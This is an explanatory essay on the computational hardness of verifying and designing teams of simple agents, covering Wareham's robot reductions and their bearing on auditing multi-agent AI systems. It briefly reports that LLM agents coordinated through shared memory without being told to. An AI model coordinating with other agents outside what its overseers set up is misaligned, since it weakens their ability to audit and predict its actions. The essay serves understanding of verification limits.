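# The computational difficulty of verifying team behaviour, and what it means for auditing multi-agent AI systems

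## Agent teams, indirect communication and computational difficulty

An agent team is a set of agents that work on a common task in a shared environment. The agents may be robots that stack blocks, insects that build a nest, or computer programs that handle a company's paperwork. The team's overall behaviour often isn't specified in any single agent's rules but emerges from the way many small actions interact. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have proved that, unless a famous conjecture is false, no fast method can predict such behaviour in every case. Companies now run teams of AI agents, and the people who audit those teams face the same kind of prediction problem.

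Termites are the usual illustration of emergence. They build mounds, though no termite has a plan of the mound. When a worker drops a pellet of mud, other workers become more likely to drop theirs in the same spot, and the pellets eventually form a column. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this mechanism stigmergy in 1959. It is a form of indirect communication, because the insects respond to the state of the building site and send one another no messages. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026), which applies the idea to blockchains, distinguishes cases where the structure itself is the stimulus, such as a half-built column, from cases where a separate marker, such as a scent trail, carries the information. Wiki pages and software repositories also work as media for stigmergy, since each editor responds to what earlier editors left there.

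In *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks*, Wareham (2022) uses "stigmergy" a little more broadly. In environment-based stigmergy, an agent responds to a change that another agent has made to the surroundings. In agent-based stigmergy, it responds to the other agent's sensed presence, as a shopper does when joining the shortest queue, and the surroundings need not change. This matters in practice because a log of every change to a shared folder would record environment-based stigmergy but could miss the agent-based kind entirely.

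Wareham also distinguishes team verification from team design. Auditors mostly do verification, which answers the yes-or-no question of whether a given team, started in a given way, will perform a given task. Design means finding agents, or rules for agents, that make a team perform the task.

### Three agents and a folder of refunds

Suppose an online shop runs three AI agents that share one folder. The intake agent reads customers' emails and saves a claim file for each request, with the order number and the amount. The checking agent opens each new claim, compares it with the shop's order records, and marks it approved or rejected. The payment agent pays every approved claim and marks it paid. The agents never message one another, so all their coordination is environment-based stigmergy. (If the payment agent also held back whenever the system's list of running programs showed the checking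 agent at work, that part would be agent-based.)

A customer asks for a refund on Monday and asks again on Wednesday because the money hasn't arrived. The intake agent files a second claim. The checking agent approves it because the order records show a genuine purchase and return. The payment agent then refunds the order a second time. Each agent has followed its rules, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time could easily pass all three.

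So the auditor has to ask a team verification question: starting from an empty folder, will these three agents pay every valid claim once and pay nothing else? The auditor may ask this about the forty emails that arrived yesterday, or about any emails that customers might ever send. If the answer is no, the shop's engineers have a design question, such as whether the intake agent should search the folder for the order number before it files anything.

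The example is simplest if each agent follows fixed rules, so that the same folder contents always lead to the same next action. This is enough to show where the difficulty comes from. Agents driven by language models are less regular, and experiments in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) showed that they can coordinate through a shared store without being told to.

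### How theorists measure difficulty

In complexity theory, a problem is a question together with infinitely many possible inputs. "Will this team pay each valid claim once?" becomes a problem when "this team" can stand for any team, folder and set of emails that can be written down. An algorithm solves the problem if it gives the right answer on every input, and theorists judge it by how its running time grows with the input size, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n³. A problem with such an algorithm is polynomial-time tractable. On an input of size 60, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes after 216,000 steps, a fraction of a millisecond on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps would run for more than 36 years on the same computer, and each unit added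 to the input size doubles that time.

Wareham warns against concluding that team verification must be intractable just because a team has so many possible configurations. A configuration is a complete snapshot of a system, consisting of every agent's position and internal state and the state of the environment. If the shop's folder holds forty claims, and each is new, approved, rejected or paid, the folder alone has 4⁴⁰ possible states, about 10²⁴. Wareham's counterexample to inferring intractability from such numbers is a problem called minimum spanning tree.

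An engineer wants to connect twenty towns by cable as cheaply as possible, and she knows the price of a link between each pair. There are 20¹⁸ ways to connect them all without a redundant loop, or about 2.6 × 10²³, nearly as many as the folder has states. She can ignore almost all of them. She lists the 190 possible links from cheapest to most expensive, goes down the list, and lays each link unless its two towns are already connected through links she has laid. This always produces a cheapest network because, whenever a group of towns is still cut off from the rest, the cheapest link out of that group can be part of a cheapest network, so she never has to undo a choice. The problem's structure makes it easy to solve despite the number of possible networks. Showing that a problem is intractable therefore requires showing that no shortcut of this kind exists, and a large number of configurations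 is not evidence either way.

For the problem known as 3-satisfiability nobody has found a polynomial-time trick. The input is a list of clauses, each with three terms, and each term is a variable or its negation. The question is whether one can make every variable true or false so that each clause contains at least one true term. Here is a small case:

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or not z)

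Three variables have eight possible assignments. Setting all three to false violates the first clause. Setting x to true satisfies every clause that contains x without a negation, and reduces the other two to (not y or z) and (y or not z), which both hold whenever y and z have the same value. So setting x to true and both y and z to false is a solution. Checking it only requires reading each clause once. Finding it was also easy with eight assignments, but a formula with a hundred variables has 2¹⁰⁰, and finding a solution may then be enormously harder than checking one.

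P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers a checker can confirm in polynomial time, given the right evidence. 3-satisfiability is in NP, and the evidence is a satisfying assignment.

Such problems are linked by reductions. A reduction efficiently translates one problem into another while preserving the answer. For example, the formula above can be translated into a puzzle about friends. The puzzle has one person for each term in each clause, twelve people in all. Two people are friends if their terms come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as x and "not x" would. Four people who are all friends with one another represent one term from each clause, and those terms can all be true together, so such a group exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The same translation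 works for a formula of any length. A fast method for finding groups of mutual friends would therefore also solve 3-satisfiability fast, so the friends problem is at least as hard.

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses the example of the friends problem, which is to find 300 Facebook users who all know each other. He writes that nobody has an algorithm significantly faster than trying every group, and that tens of thousands of problems reduce to one another, so a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Wareham's proof that team verification is hard uses such a reduction, translating formulas into teams of robots.

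An auditor might ask whether some sequence of a hundred emails makes the shop's agents pay a refund twice. If each email sets off only a few actions, this question is in NP, because anyone can confirm a yes by replaying the sequence. Auditors usually want to show instead that no such sequence exists. A single bad sequence disproves this, but proving it seems to require checking every sequence. Problems whose no-answers have quickly checkable evidence form the class coNP, and a coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class.

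PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose the shop's agents could also reopen old claims, and the auditor wants to know whether they will ever finish. Simulating them takes little memory, because the simulator needs only the current configuration. Leaving aside the agents' internal states, forty claims at two bits each fit in ten bytes. But the simulation could take a very long time, since the run could pass through as many as 4⁴⁰ configurations before it repeated one. The simulator can detect a repeat with a step counter, which needs about ten more bytes. Once the count exceeds the number of possible configurations, the run must be in a loop. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP, so a PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem mentioned so far.

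Runs of that length are one reason to introduce a step bound, a limit fixed in advance on how many steps a team may take. The question is then whether the team will finish within the limit, rather than whether it will ever finish. For the shop, the limit might be 500 actions for each day's claims. In theoretical work, it usually grows with the size of the system. Wareham calls his version completability and allows a team 10 × (|E| + |Q|)³ steps, where |E| is the size of the environment and |Q| is the number of internal states an agent can have. With 400 squares of ground and one-state agents, this polynomial bound allows about 645 million steps.

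Undecidable problems are harder than those in any of these classes, because no algorithm solves them on every input, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. If some program could always answer correctly, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, making the prediction wrong. Checking a fixed team of rule-following agents in a finite environment is decidable, because there are finitely many configurations and an exhaustive check would eventually end. The problem can become undecidable when something has no limit, for instance when the folder can grow forever or when the auditor asks about teams of every size at once.

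### How far a hardness result reaches

A hardness result applies to a problem with its whole class of inputs. If P ≠ NP, proving a problem NP-hard rules out a single fast method that is right about every team, but it doesn't show that any one team is intractable. For the shop's three agents and yesterday's forty emails, the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" solves that case instantly, though nobody may know which.

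NP-hardness also describes only the worst cases. One family of difficult inputs is enough to make a problem NP-hard, and the proof doesn't show how often those inputs occur in practice. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow recalls a 1979 textbook cartoon suggesting that an employee could justify giving up on a problem to his boss by showing that it was NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP). He no longer teaches it that way, because good tools now solve or approximate many practical cases of satisfiability and route planning. In Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), he goes further, writing that "you have to search out hard problems". However, his examples are problems for which programmers have spent decades building solvers. Someone would have to study the teams that companies deploy to find out whether they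 produce easy or difficult inputs.

Most of these results also depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no quick solution. If P equalled NP, 3-satisfiability would have a polynomial-time algorithm, and NP-hardness alone would no longer be a sign of intractability. PSPACE-hardness implies intractability under the weaker assumption that P ≠ PSPACE, and undecidability results need no conjecture. P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a proof that VP and VNP, algebraic relatives of P and NP, are different. Many experts had seen this as a step to take before P versus NP, but it is unknown whether it helps resolve that problem.

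Most researchers believe the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Bill Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, gives his reasons in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for satisfiability, and he finds it more persuasive that such an algorithm would put every problem in NP into P. He says neither reason is a proof. Fortnow points out that the mathematical answer might not settle the practical question. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and even if P ≠ NP, solvers could do well on every case people care about.

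The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, held that every algorithm for 3-satisfiability needs time 2 to the power cn, for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it, and so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with algorithms whose running times have exponents that grow more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Theorists had derived many other lower bounds from the hypothesis, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, and those bounds have lost their support. The new running times are still far above polynomial, so the status of P ≠ NP is unchanged. The new algorithms also don't help solve real formulas. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹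 variables and clauses, which covers anything that would fit in a computer's memory.

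## Checking one team in one known environment

Wareham deliberately chose robots that are nearly as simple as possible for his theorem on team verification. Earlier theorists had studied agents that could run arbitrary programs. *Putting it together* (Wareham and Vardy, 2017) points out that such agents are unsurprisingly hard to check, and that this finding doesn't indicate which restrictions would make checking easier. Wareham and Vardy instead studied robots on a grid that follow short lists of rules. If checking is hard even for these robots, the cleverness of the individual agents can't be the reason.

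### The grid and the robots

The environment, E, is a finite grid. Each square is either free or an obstacle, and each has a type, such as grass, gravel or wall. A robot occupies one free square. At each step it moves one square north, south, east or west, or stays still. It can sense the type of every square within a fixed number of grid steps, r, and a square with another robot on it registers as "robot". If r is 0, it senses only the square it stands on. A robot can also change the type of its own square or of the four squares next to it.

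A robot follows condition-action rules, each with five parts: the internal state the robot must be in, a condition on what it senses, a change to make to nearby squares (possibly none), a move, and the state to enter next. The condition can combine tests with "and", "or" and "not", for example "the square to the north is wall and the square to the east holds no robot". A default rule can apply when no other condition holds. A robot with only one state has no memory, so its next action depends only on what it currently senses. AI textbooks call such a robot a simple reflex agent.

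All the robots in a team move simultaneously. Their sensors and motors never fail, and they send one another no messages. If two robots try to enter or change the same square, or a robot runs into an obstacle, the run ends in failure. Nothing in the model is random, and a robot must never have two applicable rules that prescribe different actions, so the starting configuration determines the rest of the run.

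A task is a target configuration. It may specify the types of certain squares, the positions of robots, their internal states, or a mixture, such as "every robot stands on the eastern edge". Wareham's only requirement is that a program can recognise the target in polynomial time. His version of the team verification problem then reads:

- **Input:** an environment E, a team T, a starting position for each robot, and a whole number #ec, which may be zero.
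- **Question:** does T, started in those positions, perform the task while changing the types of squares at most #ec times?

The checker knows the complete map, every robot's full rules and the exact starting positions. In the online shop, this would mean knowing all of yesterday's emails and each agent's exact program.

Wareham and Vardy give an example of a team that is easy to follow. On a grid ten squares wide and seven high, two parallel walls, each nine squares long, form a corridor from west to east. Nine identical robots with three states each stand side by side along the southern wall. One marked square, the seed, lies just beyond the eastern end of the corridor. Each robot walks north until it senses a wall, then south until it senses a wall, and repeats. When it senses a marked square directly to its east, it marks the square it stands on, steps aside and leaves eastwards. The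 easternmost robot senses the seed first. The robot to its west then senses the new mark, and so a line of marked squares grows westwards along the corridor. The nine robots mark one square each, so the answer to the verification question is yes if #ec is nine and no if it is eight.

Suppose someone moves the seed to the row just below the northern wall. When the easternmost robot reaches that row, it senses the wall and the seed at the same time. One rule requires it to turn round and another requires it to mark its square and leave, so the run fails before any robot has marked anything. The robots are the same as before, so a reviewer who read only their rules would have no reason to change the verdict.

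### A counter made of robots

Wareham's Result A is that no algorithm solves team verification in polynomial time unless P = NP, even if all the robots follow the same rules, have a single state and never change a square. The proof is a reduction from 3-satisfiability. It translates any formula into a grid and a team in which one particular robot eventually moves one square if the formula has a solution, and otherwise never moves.

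The team tries every assignment in turn. With |U| variables, Wareham uses |U| + 3 robots as a binary counter. The positions of the "Variable" robots show which variables are currently true. The other three types of robot in the counter, named Carry, CarryDetect and CarrySignal, handle carrying. Adding one to a binary number starts at the last digit. If the digit is 0, it becomes 1 and the addition is finished. If it is 1, it becomes 0 and the carry passes to the next digit, so 011 becomes 100. The robots have no memory and don't write on the squares, so only a robot's position can record that a carry is under way.

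A smaller counter, with a single carrying robot, shows how this can work. Here is its grid for three variables, with north at the top:

| West edge | x | y | z | East edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (unused) | true | true | true | evaluator |
| (unused) | false | false | false | target |
| end | carry | carry | carry | start |
| (unused) | return | return | return | corner |

Each variable has a robot that stands on the "true" or the "false" square of its column. All three begin on "false". The carrying robot begins on the start square and moves west. Whenever it stands on the carry square of a column, that column's robot switches to its other square.

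At the same moment, the carrying robot checks the square directly north of it. If a robot is there, the variable was false and the carry is complete. The carrying robot then moves south, travels east along the return squares and goes north from the corner to the start square, ready to add one again. If no robot is there, the variable was true, and the carrying robot moves west to the next column. If it reaches the end square, it stays there.

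To get from 011 to 100, the carrying robot passes z and then y, which both switch to false, and then x, which switches to true and sends the robot back. On the way, the positions briefly show 010 and 000. This is harmless because these are also possible assignments, and the evaluator may react to any assignment that solves the formula.

The evaluator is a fifth robot, in the north-east corner. Its only rule is to move one square south, onto the target, if every clause of the formula contains a true term. It treats x as true if a robot stands on x's true square, and as false otherwise.

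The formula in the previous section had four clauses, each of which ruled out one of the eight assignments. If it gains the clauses (x or y or not z), (x or not y or z) and (not x or y or z), only one assignment survives, and the counter has to run to its last reading to find it:

| Reading | x | y | z | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | false | x or y or z |
| 2 | false | false | true | x or y or not z |
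| 3 | false | true | false | x or not y or z |
| 4 | false | true | true | x or not y or not z |
| 5 | true | false | false | not x or y or z |
| 6 | true | false | true | not x or y or not z |
| 7 | true | true | false | not x or not y or z |
| 8 | true | true | true | none |

The last reading appears after 34 steps, and the evaluator moves on the 35th. With only the original four clauses, it would have moved at the second reading. With an eighth clause, (not x or not y or not z), it would never move. The carrying robot would eventually reach the end square, after which nothing on the grid would change.

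Writing down the grid and the rules takes little time, even for a long formula, because each variable adds only one column and one robot. But running the team takes far longer. With sixty variables, 62 robots on 248 squares need about 7 × 10¹⁸ steps to show every assignment, and simulating that many steps at a billion a second would take about 220 years. The reduction only passes the description to an algorithm for team verification and never runs the team, so a fast verification algorithm would also solve 3-satisfiability fast.

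With n variables, the counter on its own shows its last reading after 6 × 2ⁿ − 2n − 8 steps, which anyone can calculate without a simulation. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for determining whether the evaluator will move before then, and this, rather than the length of the run, makes the answer hard to find.

Suppose the task is instead for the carrying robot to reach the end square while the evaluator is still in its corner. With this small counter, the team performs the task exactly when the formula has no solution, so team verification is also coNP-hard.

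### One set of rules for every robot

Wareham's construction starts with five types of robot, the four in the counter and the evaluator, and he wants all the robots to be identical. He can merge the types because robots of different types never enter the same part of the grid. He gives each part its own type of square and adds a condition to every rule so that it applies only on squares of the matching type. The Carry robot's rules, for example, apply only when the robot is standing on a Carry square. He then gives every robot the combined list of rules. A robot on a Carry square behaves like a Carry robot because only the Carry rules can apply there.

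In Wareham and Vardy's original version, devised for construction tasks, the evaluator also marked the square it moved to. Wareham's broader definition of a task makes the mark unnecessary, because a robot's arrival on a square can itself be the target. Once he removes the mark, the team is homogeneous, each robot has one state, and #ec is zero.

Using more varied or more capable robots does not make the general problem of checking a team easier. Wareham shows this by adding a pen with obstacles on every side and putting extra robots in it, with any number of states and kinds of rules. These robots can never get out or affect the rest, so the enlarged team is as hard to check as the original. Raising the limit on changes does not help either, because a team that changes nothing stays within any limit.

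The robots coordinate entirely through agent-based stigmergy. The variable robots react to where the carrying robots are, and the evaluator reacts to where the variable robots are. Wareham remarks that people who discuss stigmergy too often assume that changes to the environment are the important part. This team makes no such changes, so a log of them would be empty.

The agents here are "simple" in the sense that they have no memory. The evaluator's one condition is still as long as the whole formula, and every robot carries it because all robots in a homogeneous team have the same full list of rules. In the small counter, the evaluator's sensing radius also has to grow with the number of variables, because it must sense all the variable robots at once. So the theorem covers agents that remember nothing, but it doesn't show that checking stays hard when agents can also sense only a few squares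 around them.

### One robot that can write

The older proof, in *Putting it together*, needs only one robot, if that robot can change the squares. The proof uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. A typical rule is "in state 3, on reading 1, write 0, move left and enter state 5". A robot's rule has the same five parts: a current state, a condition, a change, a move and a next state. A robot on a row of squares can therefore act as the head, with the row as its tape and the types of the squares as its symbols. Its sensing radius can be zero, because a Turing machine reads only the square under its head.

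The binary counter shows the difference this makes. Wareham's kind of counter used three robots to hold three digits, but here the digits are marks on the ground and a single robot can update them. To turn 011 into 100, the robot starts at the eastern end of the row, changes 1 to 0, moves west, changes the next 1 to 0, moves west again, changes 0 to 1, and walks back. It needs one state for carrying and another for returning.

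Wareham and Vardy (2022) set out the construction in detail in *Environmental Sensing Options for Robot Teams*. They start from the question of whether a given Turing machine will accept (enter a particular state that stands for yes) a given input using at most k squares of tape. This question was already known to be PSPACE-complete, which means that it is both PSPACE-hard and in PSPACE.

The input sits at the western end of a row, followed by blank squares and one special square at the eastern end. The robot has the machine's rules and a few added ones. If it enters the accepting state, it walks east to the special square, builds the required structure there, and stops. The robot therefore builds the structure if the machine accepts within its allotted tape. Conversely, if the structure appears, the machine must have accepted, because only the added rules can take the robot to the special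 square, and they start from the accepting state.

Their 2022 paper is about robots that sense chemicals or other fields instead of seeing types of squares, and almost the same proof works. They give each symbol its own scent, which has strength 1 at its source and drops by 1 with each square of distance. A robot can therefore detect a scent only when standing on its source, so it can read the row as well as a robot that sees the squares.

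This makes team verification PSPACE-hard. If a program can answer a yes-or-no question with a polynomial amount of memory, a Turing machine can answer it with a polynomial amount of tape. If a robot has that machine's rules and a row of squares as long as the tape, the question becomes whether the robot will ever build a structure. A fast method for team verification would therefore quickly answer every question of this kind, including planning problems and many games.

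Team verification is also no harder than this, because the step-by-step simulation described for the shop works for robots too. The program needs little memory to evaluate each robot's conditions, look for collisions and count the changes. It outputs yes if the target appears within the limit on changes, and no if the run fails, exceeds that limit or enters a loop. Team verification is therefore in PSPACE, which makes it PSPACE-complete.

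Result A needs a stronger assumption. Wareham proves only NP-hardness for robots that never write, so Result A depends on P ≠ NP, while the result for the single writing robot needs only P ≠ PSPACE.

A single robot that can't write is easy to check. Only its position and state can change, so it must begin to repeat itself within |E| × |Q| steps, where |Q| is its number of states. With 400 squares and three states, simulating 1,200 steps is enough. The two proofs show that this guarantee can be lost in either of two ways: the robot can leave marks and read them later, or there are many other robots whose positions store information it can't. In both cases the system as a whole has a large memory, although each robot has little or none.

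An auditor could simplify the online shop by replacing its three agents with one, which would remove any difficulty caused by agents sensing one another. But if the remaining agent can write to the folder and act later on what it finds there, the folder serves as a tape, and checking agents with a tape is still hard in general. Keeping all three agents but removing their write access would leave the difficulty caused by sensing, if they can still sense one another.

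### What the robots leave out

Wareham says his results don't apply directly to agents that behave probabilistically, act at different times or move continuously in the real world, but he still thinks they give engineers a reason for caution. His robots are hard to check even without the faulty sensors, imprecise movements and incomplete maps that people usually blame, so those problems can't explain all of the difficulty.

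Wareham and Vardy argue that hardness in a simple model carries over to more general ones. A tool that could verify teams whose sensors fail at a given rate could also verify error-free robots, with the rate set to zero, so it couldn't be fast on every input. The same reasoning applies to three-dimensional grids, rules that fire with given probabilities, and environments that are only partly known. The argument works only if the broader class includes the simple robots. A tool for teams whose rules fire with probability one half, for example, doesn't have to work for robots whose rules always fire. Wareham and Vardy mention the extreme case of probability zero, where the team never does anything and a program can verify it correctly by always answering "no".

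Restrictions can undo the result in the same way. Wareham insists that his phrase "in general" was "not mere rhetoric", and he calls his theorems interim guidelines about where fast methods may exist. In *Putting it together*, he and Vardy warn against concluding that the methods engineers now use must be bad, because those methods may succeed by exploiting some regularity in the structures that people usually want to build. They add that relying on such a regularity without knowing what it is would be risky, because nobody will notice when a new case lacks it. Both proofs also allow runs of exponential length, which led the authors to introduce a step bound for their work on design.

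Continuous movement is harder to assess, because a continuous world doesn't contain the grid as a special case. Making a problem continuous sometimes makes it much easier. For example, finding the best whole-number quantities under linear constraints is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm exists if fractions are allowed. Wareham and Vardy conjecture that their conclusions hold for real robots, but write that "the hard truth is that we don't know yet".

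This gap matters less for software, because a program that reads and writes files already acts in discrete steps. Timing matters more, because the counter relies on every robot moving at once. If the carrying robot in the small version moved before the variable robot above it had reacted, that variable would never switch, and the count would go wrong. Wareham and Vardy proved their original counter result only for synchronous teams, and most software agents don't act in lockstep. The proof with one writing robot avoids this problem, because a single robot has no teammates to synchronise or exchange messages with. That result therefore holds for synchronous and asynchronous teams alike, under any communication rules, so it is safer to cite for agents that share a folder and act whenever they are ready.

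## Choosing the agents for a team

A single robot that can't change its surroundings is easy to check, but choosing its rules can still be intractable. Wareham proves this for team design, where the designer knows the environment, the task and the starting positions and must choose the agents.

He studies two versions of the problem. In the first, the designer builds a controller (a robot's full set of rules) from a library of single rules such as "on gravel, move east". The controller can have at most |Q| states and d rules per state. In the second, the designer chooses the team from a library of finished robots. The designer must either produce a team that performs the task or report that the library can't supply one. Deciding which of an agent's permissions to switch on or off is a problem of the first kind, and deciding which finished agents to buy is one of the second.

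Both versions have the step bound of 10 × (|E| + |Q|)³, which rules out exponentially long runs like the robot counter's. We can therefore check a proposed team in polynomial time by simulating it up to the bound, so any remaining difficulty in design must come from choosing the agents.

The 10 and the 3 are constants because a short input that set its own values could permit an exponentially long run. An exponent with only ten binary digits, for example, can be as large as 1,023. Earlier papers let each input specify these values, a flaw that *Swarm Control for Distributed Construction* (Wareham, de Haan and colleagues, 2020) corrected.

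### A robot with two rules to choose

Wareham's Result B concerns the first version. The proof is a reduction from an NP-hard problem called dominating set. For example, the input could be a map of which towns in a county are neighbours, and the question would be whether k ambulance stations are enough for every town to have a station or be next to a town that has one.

With four towns in a row, v1–v2–v3–v4, and two stations, placing the stations in v2 and v3 covers every town, since v1 is next to v2 and v4 is next to v3. Placing them in v1 and v2 does not cover v4, because its only neighbour, v3, has no station.

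The reduction turns the map into a grid and a library of rules for one robot. The robot has a single state, senses only the square it stands on and changes nothing. The library has a rule for each town, of the form "on a square labelled v2, move east", and a default rule, "otherwise, move north". With two stations, the robot may have three rules. One has to be the default, because the robot can't cross unlabelled squares without it, so the designer chooses the other two.

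For |V| towns, the grid has |V| + 1 columns and |V|² + 1 rows, so here it is 5 by 17. Each of the first four columns represents a town and contains the labels of that town and its neighbours. The labels in each column lie further north than those in the column before, so a robot that moves east into a column always arrives below that column's labels. The robot starts in the south-west corner and has to reach the north-east corner. Since it can never go south or west, it passes each label at most once.

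| Column | Labels, from south to north | Robot with rules for v2 and v3 | Robot with rules for v1 and v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | v1, v2 | leaves at v2 | leaves at v1 |
| v2 | v1, v2, v3 | leaves at v2 | leaves at v1 |
| v3 | v2, v3, v4 | leaves at v2 | leaves at v2 |
| v4 | v3, v4 | leaves at v3 | finds no match |

The robot with rules for v2 and v3 crosses every column and reaches its target after 20 steps, four east and sixteen north, well within the step bound of more than six million. The robot with rules for v1 and v2 reaches v4's column, walks north past both labels and runs into the edge of the grid, so the run fails. In general, a robot leaves a town's column only if it has a rule for that town or one of its neighbours. It therefore crosses the whole grid exactly when the towns it has rules for form a dominating set. Four of the six possible pairs of rules on this map succeed.

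With a hundred towns and ten stations, a successful run takes 10,100 steps, which a computer simulating a billion steps a second finishes in about ten microseconds. But there are 17 trillion ways to choose the ten rules, and trying them all would take more than five years. With twenty stations, it would take about 170 million years. The reduction, rather than these numbers, proves intractability, because a fast method for building controllers would also solve dominating set fast.

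This robot has no teammates and leaves no marks, so the difficulty can't come from communication. Wareham notes that agent-based stigmergy is essential to his proofs about checking teams and about mixed teams, but not to this one. The library isn't the cause either, because the problem is also hard in an earlier version that Wareham and Vardy describe, where the designer writes the rules from scratch and an extra area of the grid forces the robot to have the right number of rules.

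Allowing more states required more work because the limit d applies to each state separately. A robot with several states could therefore carry extra rules and cover more towns than it should. Wareham adds an entrance area that the robot can cross only by using a different state for each column. By the time it reaches the towns, it has only one state's rules left to use.

### One kind of agent or two

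Picking finished robots from a library is easy if they must all be the same (Result C). The method is to take each robot in the library, fill the team with copies of it and simulate the team up to the step bound, checking for the target after every step. On a grid of 400 squares, testing fifty one-state candidates takes at most about 32 billion team steps in total. The method also works for robots that have many states or change their surroundings.

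Result B also covers teams whose members all follow the same rules, so uniformity alone doesn't make design easy. The difficulty depends on how many candidates the library describes. A hundred separate rules can be combined into trillions of different robots, while a catalogue of a hundred finished robots contains only a hundred candidates.

Allowing different kinds of robot on the same team increases the number of candidates in a similar way. With two kinds in the library and twenty places on the team, there are two teams whose robots are all the same kind. If each place can have either kind, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible assignments, and each additional place doubles that number.

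Result D is that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a working assignment when one exists, even with only two kinds of robot, each with one state. Wareham and colleagues give the full proof, another reduction from 3-satisfiability. The library has a "true" robot and a "false" robot. Each variable has its own column with one robot at the bottom, so choosing the robots means choosing a truth value for each variable. Each row except the top one represents a clause. In the row for (not x or not y or z), the squares in the x and y columns are labelled "false" and the square in the z column is labelled "true".

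The robots start side by side and have to reach the top row. Under their rules, slightly simplified, a robot waits if a neighbour is a row behind it. Otherwise it moves up if a neighbour is a row ahead, or if the label under it matches its own kind. One matching robot is therefore enough to get the whole line past a clause, but if no robot matches, the line stops permanently.

For the four-clause formula from the first section, a team with a "true" robot for x and "false" robots for y and z climbs all four rows. If the robot for y is "true" instead, the line gets stuck in the second row, where the labels are false, false, true and the robots are true, true, false. Three "true" robots would also succeed, and the method for homogeneous teams would find them. To prevent this, Wareham adds one variable that must be true and another that must be false, so that every working team contains both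 kinds of robot.

Wareham and colleagues prove that choosing a team stays hard even when a working team is guaranteed to exist, so the difficulty isn't limited to inputs with no solution, where a program has to search everything. A proposed team can be checked quickly by simulation, because a working team finishes in fewer steps than the grid has squares. Suppose a program could always find a working team quickly under the guarantee. Anyone could then run it without the guarantee, stop it at its time limit and simulate any team it had proposed. If that team failed, or the program proposed none, no working team would exist. The program would therefore also solve the original problem, in which a working team may not exist.

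Result D depends on where each robot starts. If the starting places were interchangeable, twenty robots of two kinds would form only 21 different teams, one for each possible number of "true" robots, and a computer could simulate them all. The problem becomes hard again when the library contains many kinds of robot. Wareham and Vardy describe another construction in which the robots circle a track and their starting order doesn't matter. The library has one robot for each town on a map, and each robot fills in the squares for its own town and the neighbouring towns. A "checker" robot completes the task only if every square has been filled in. The designer therefore has to choose k town robots that together fill in every square, which is the dominating set problem again.

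Choosing a homogeneous team is easy only if there is nothing else to choose. Wareham and colleagues consider an operator who adjusts a swarm of identical robots just before it starts. Choosing which squares to relabel is NP-hard, and so is choosing which robots to push one square to the side. One of their proofs uses a single robot and a library with one entry, and the operator decides only when to restart the robot. The robot walks down a column, marking a square each time it restarts, and at the bottom checks whether the marked squares form a dominating set. Because control remains hard when the robots are identical and all the changes come at the start, Wareham and colleagues think the number of possible combinations of commands is an under-appreciated cause of the difficulty of swarm control, which researchers had often attributed to mixed teams and timing.

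### Chance and partial observation

The results so far assume that the agents never make errors and that the designer can predict every step. Researchers in automated planning use a model without these assumptions, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. For each state of the system and each combination of the agents' actions, the model gives the reward and the probability of each possible next state. Each agent receives only its own observations, which may reveal only part of the state. A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible sequence of its own observations. The designer asks whether any set of policies, one for each agent, has an expected total reward over T steps that reaches a given threshold.

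Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this question is NEXP-complete, even for two agents and T smaller than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems whose yes-answers a checker can confirm in exponential time, using evidence that may itself be exponentially long, and NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of these. P and NEXP are known to be different, so no polynomial-time method exists for this question, whether or not P equals NP.

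The evidence is long because policies are long. Suppose an agent has two actions and makes one of two observations after each action. Over three steps, its policy has to specify an action for each of 7 histories, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible policies. Over ten steps, there are 1,023 histories and 2¹⁰²³ possible policies. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that exact solutions may in practice take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially.

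Even when chance affects outcomes, the design question can be answered in polynomial time for one agent that always sees the full state. It is PSPACE-complete for one agent with a partial view, and NEXP-complete for two agents, even if their combined observations always reveal the full state. If such a pair could pool their observations at every step, one planner could act for both, and the polynomial-time method would work.

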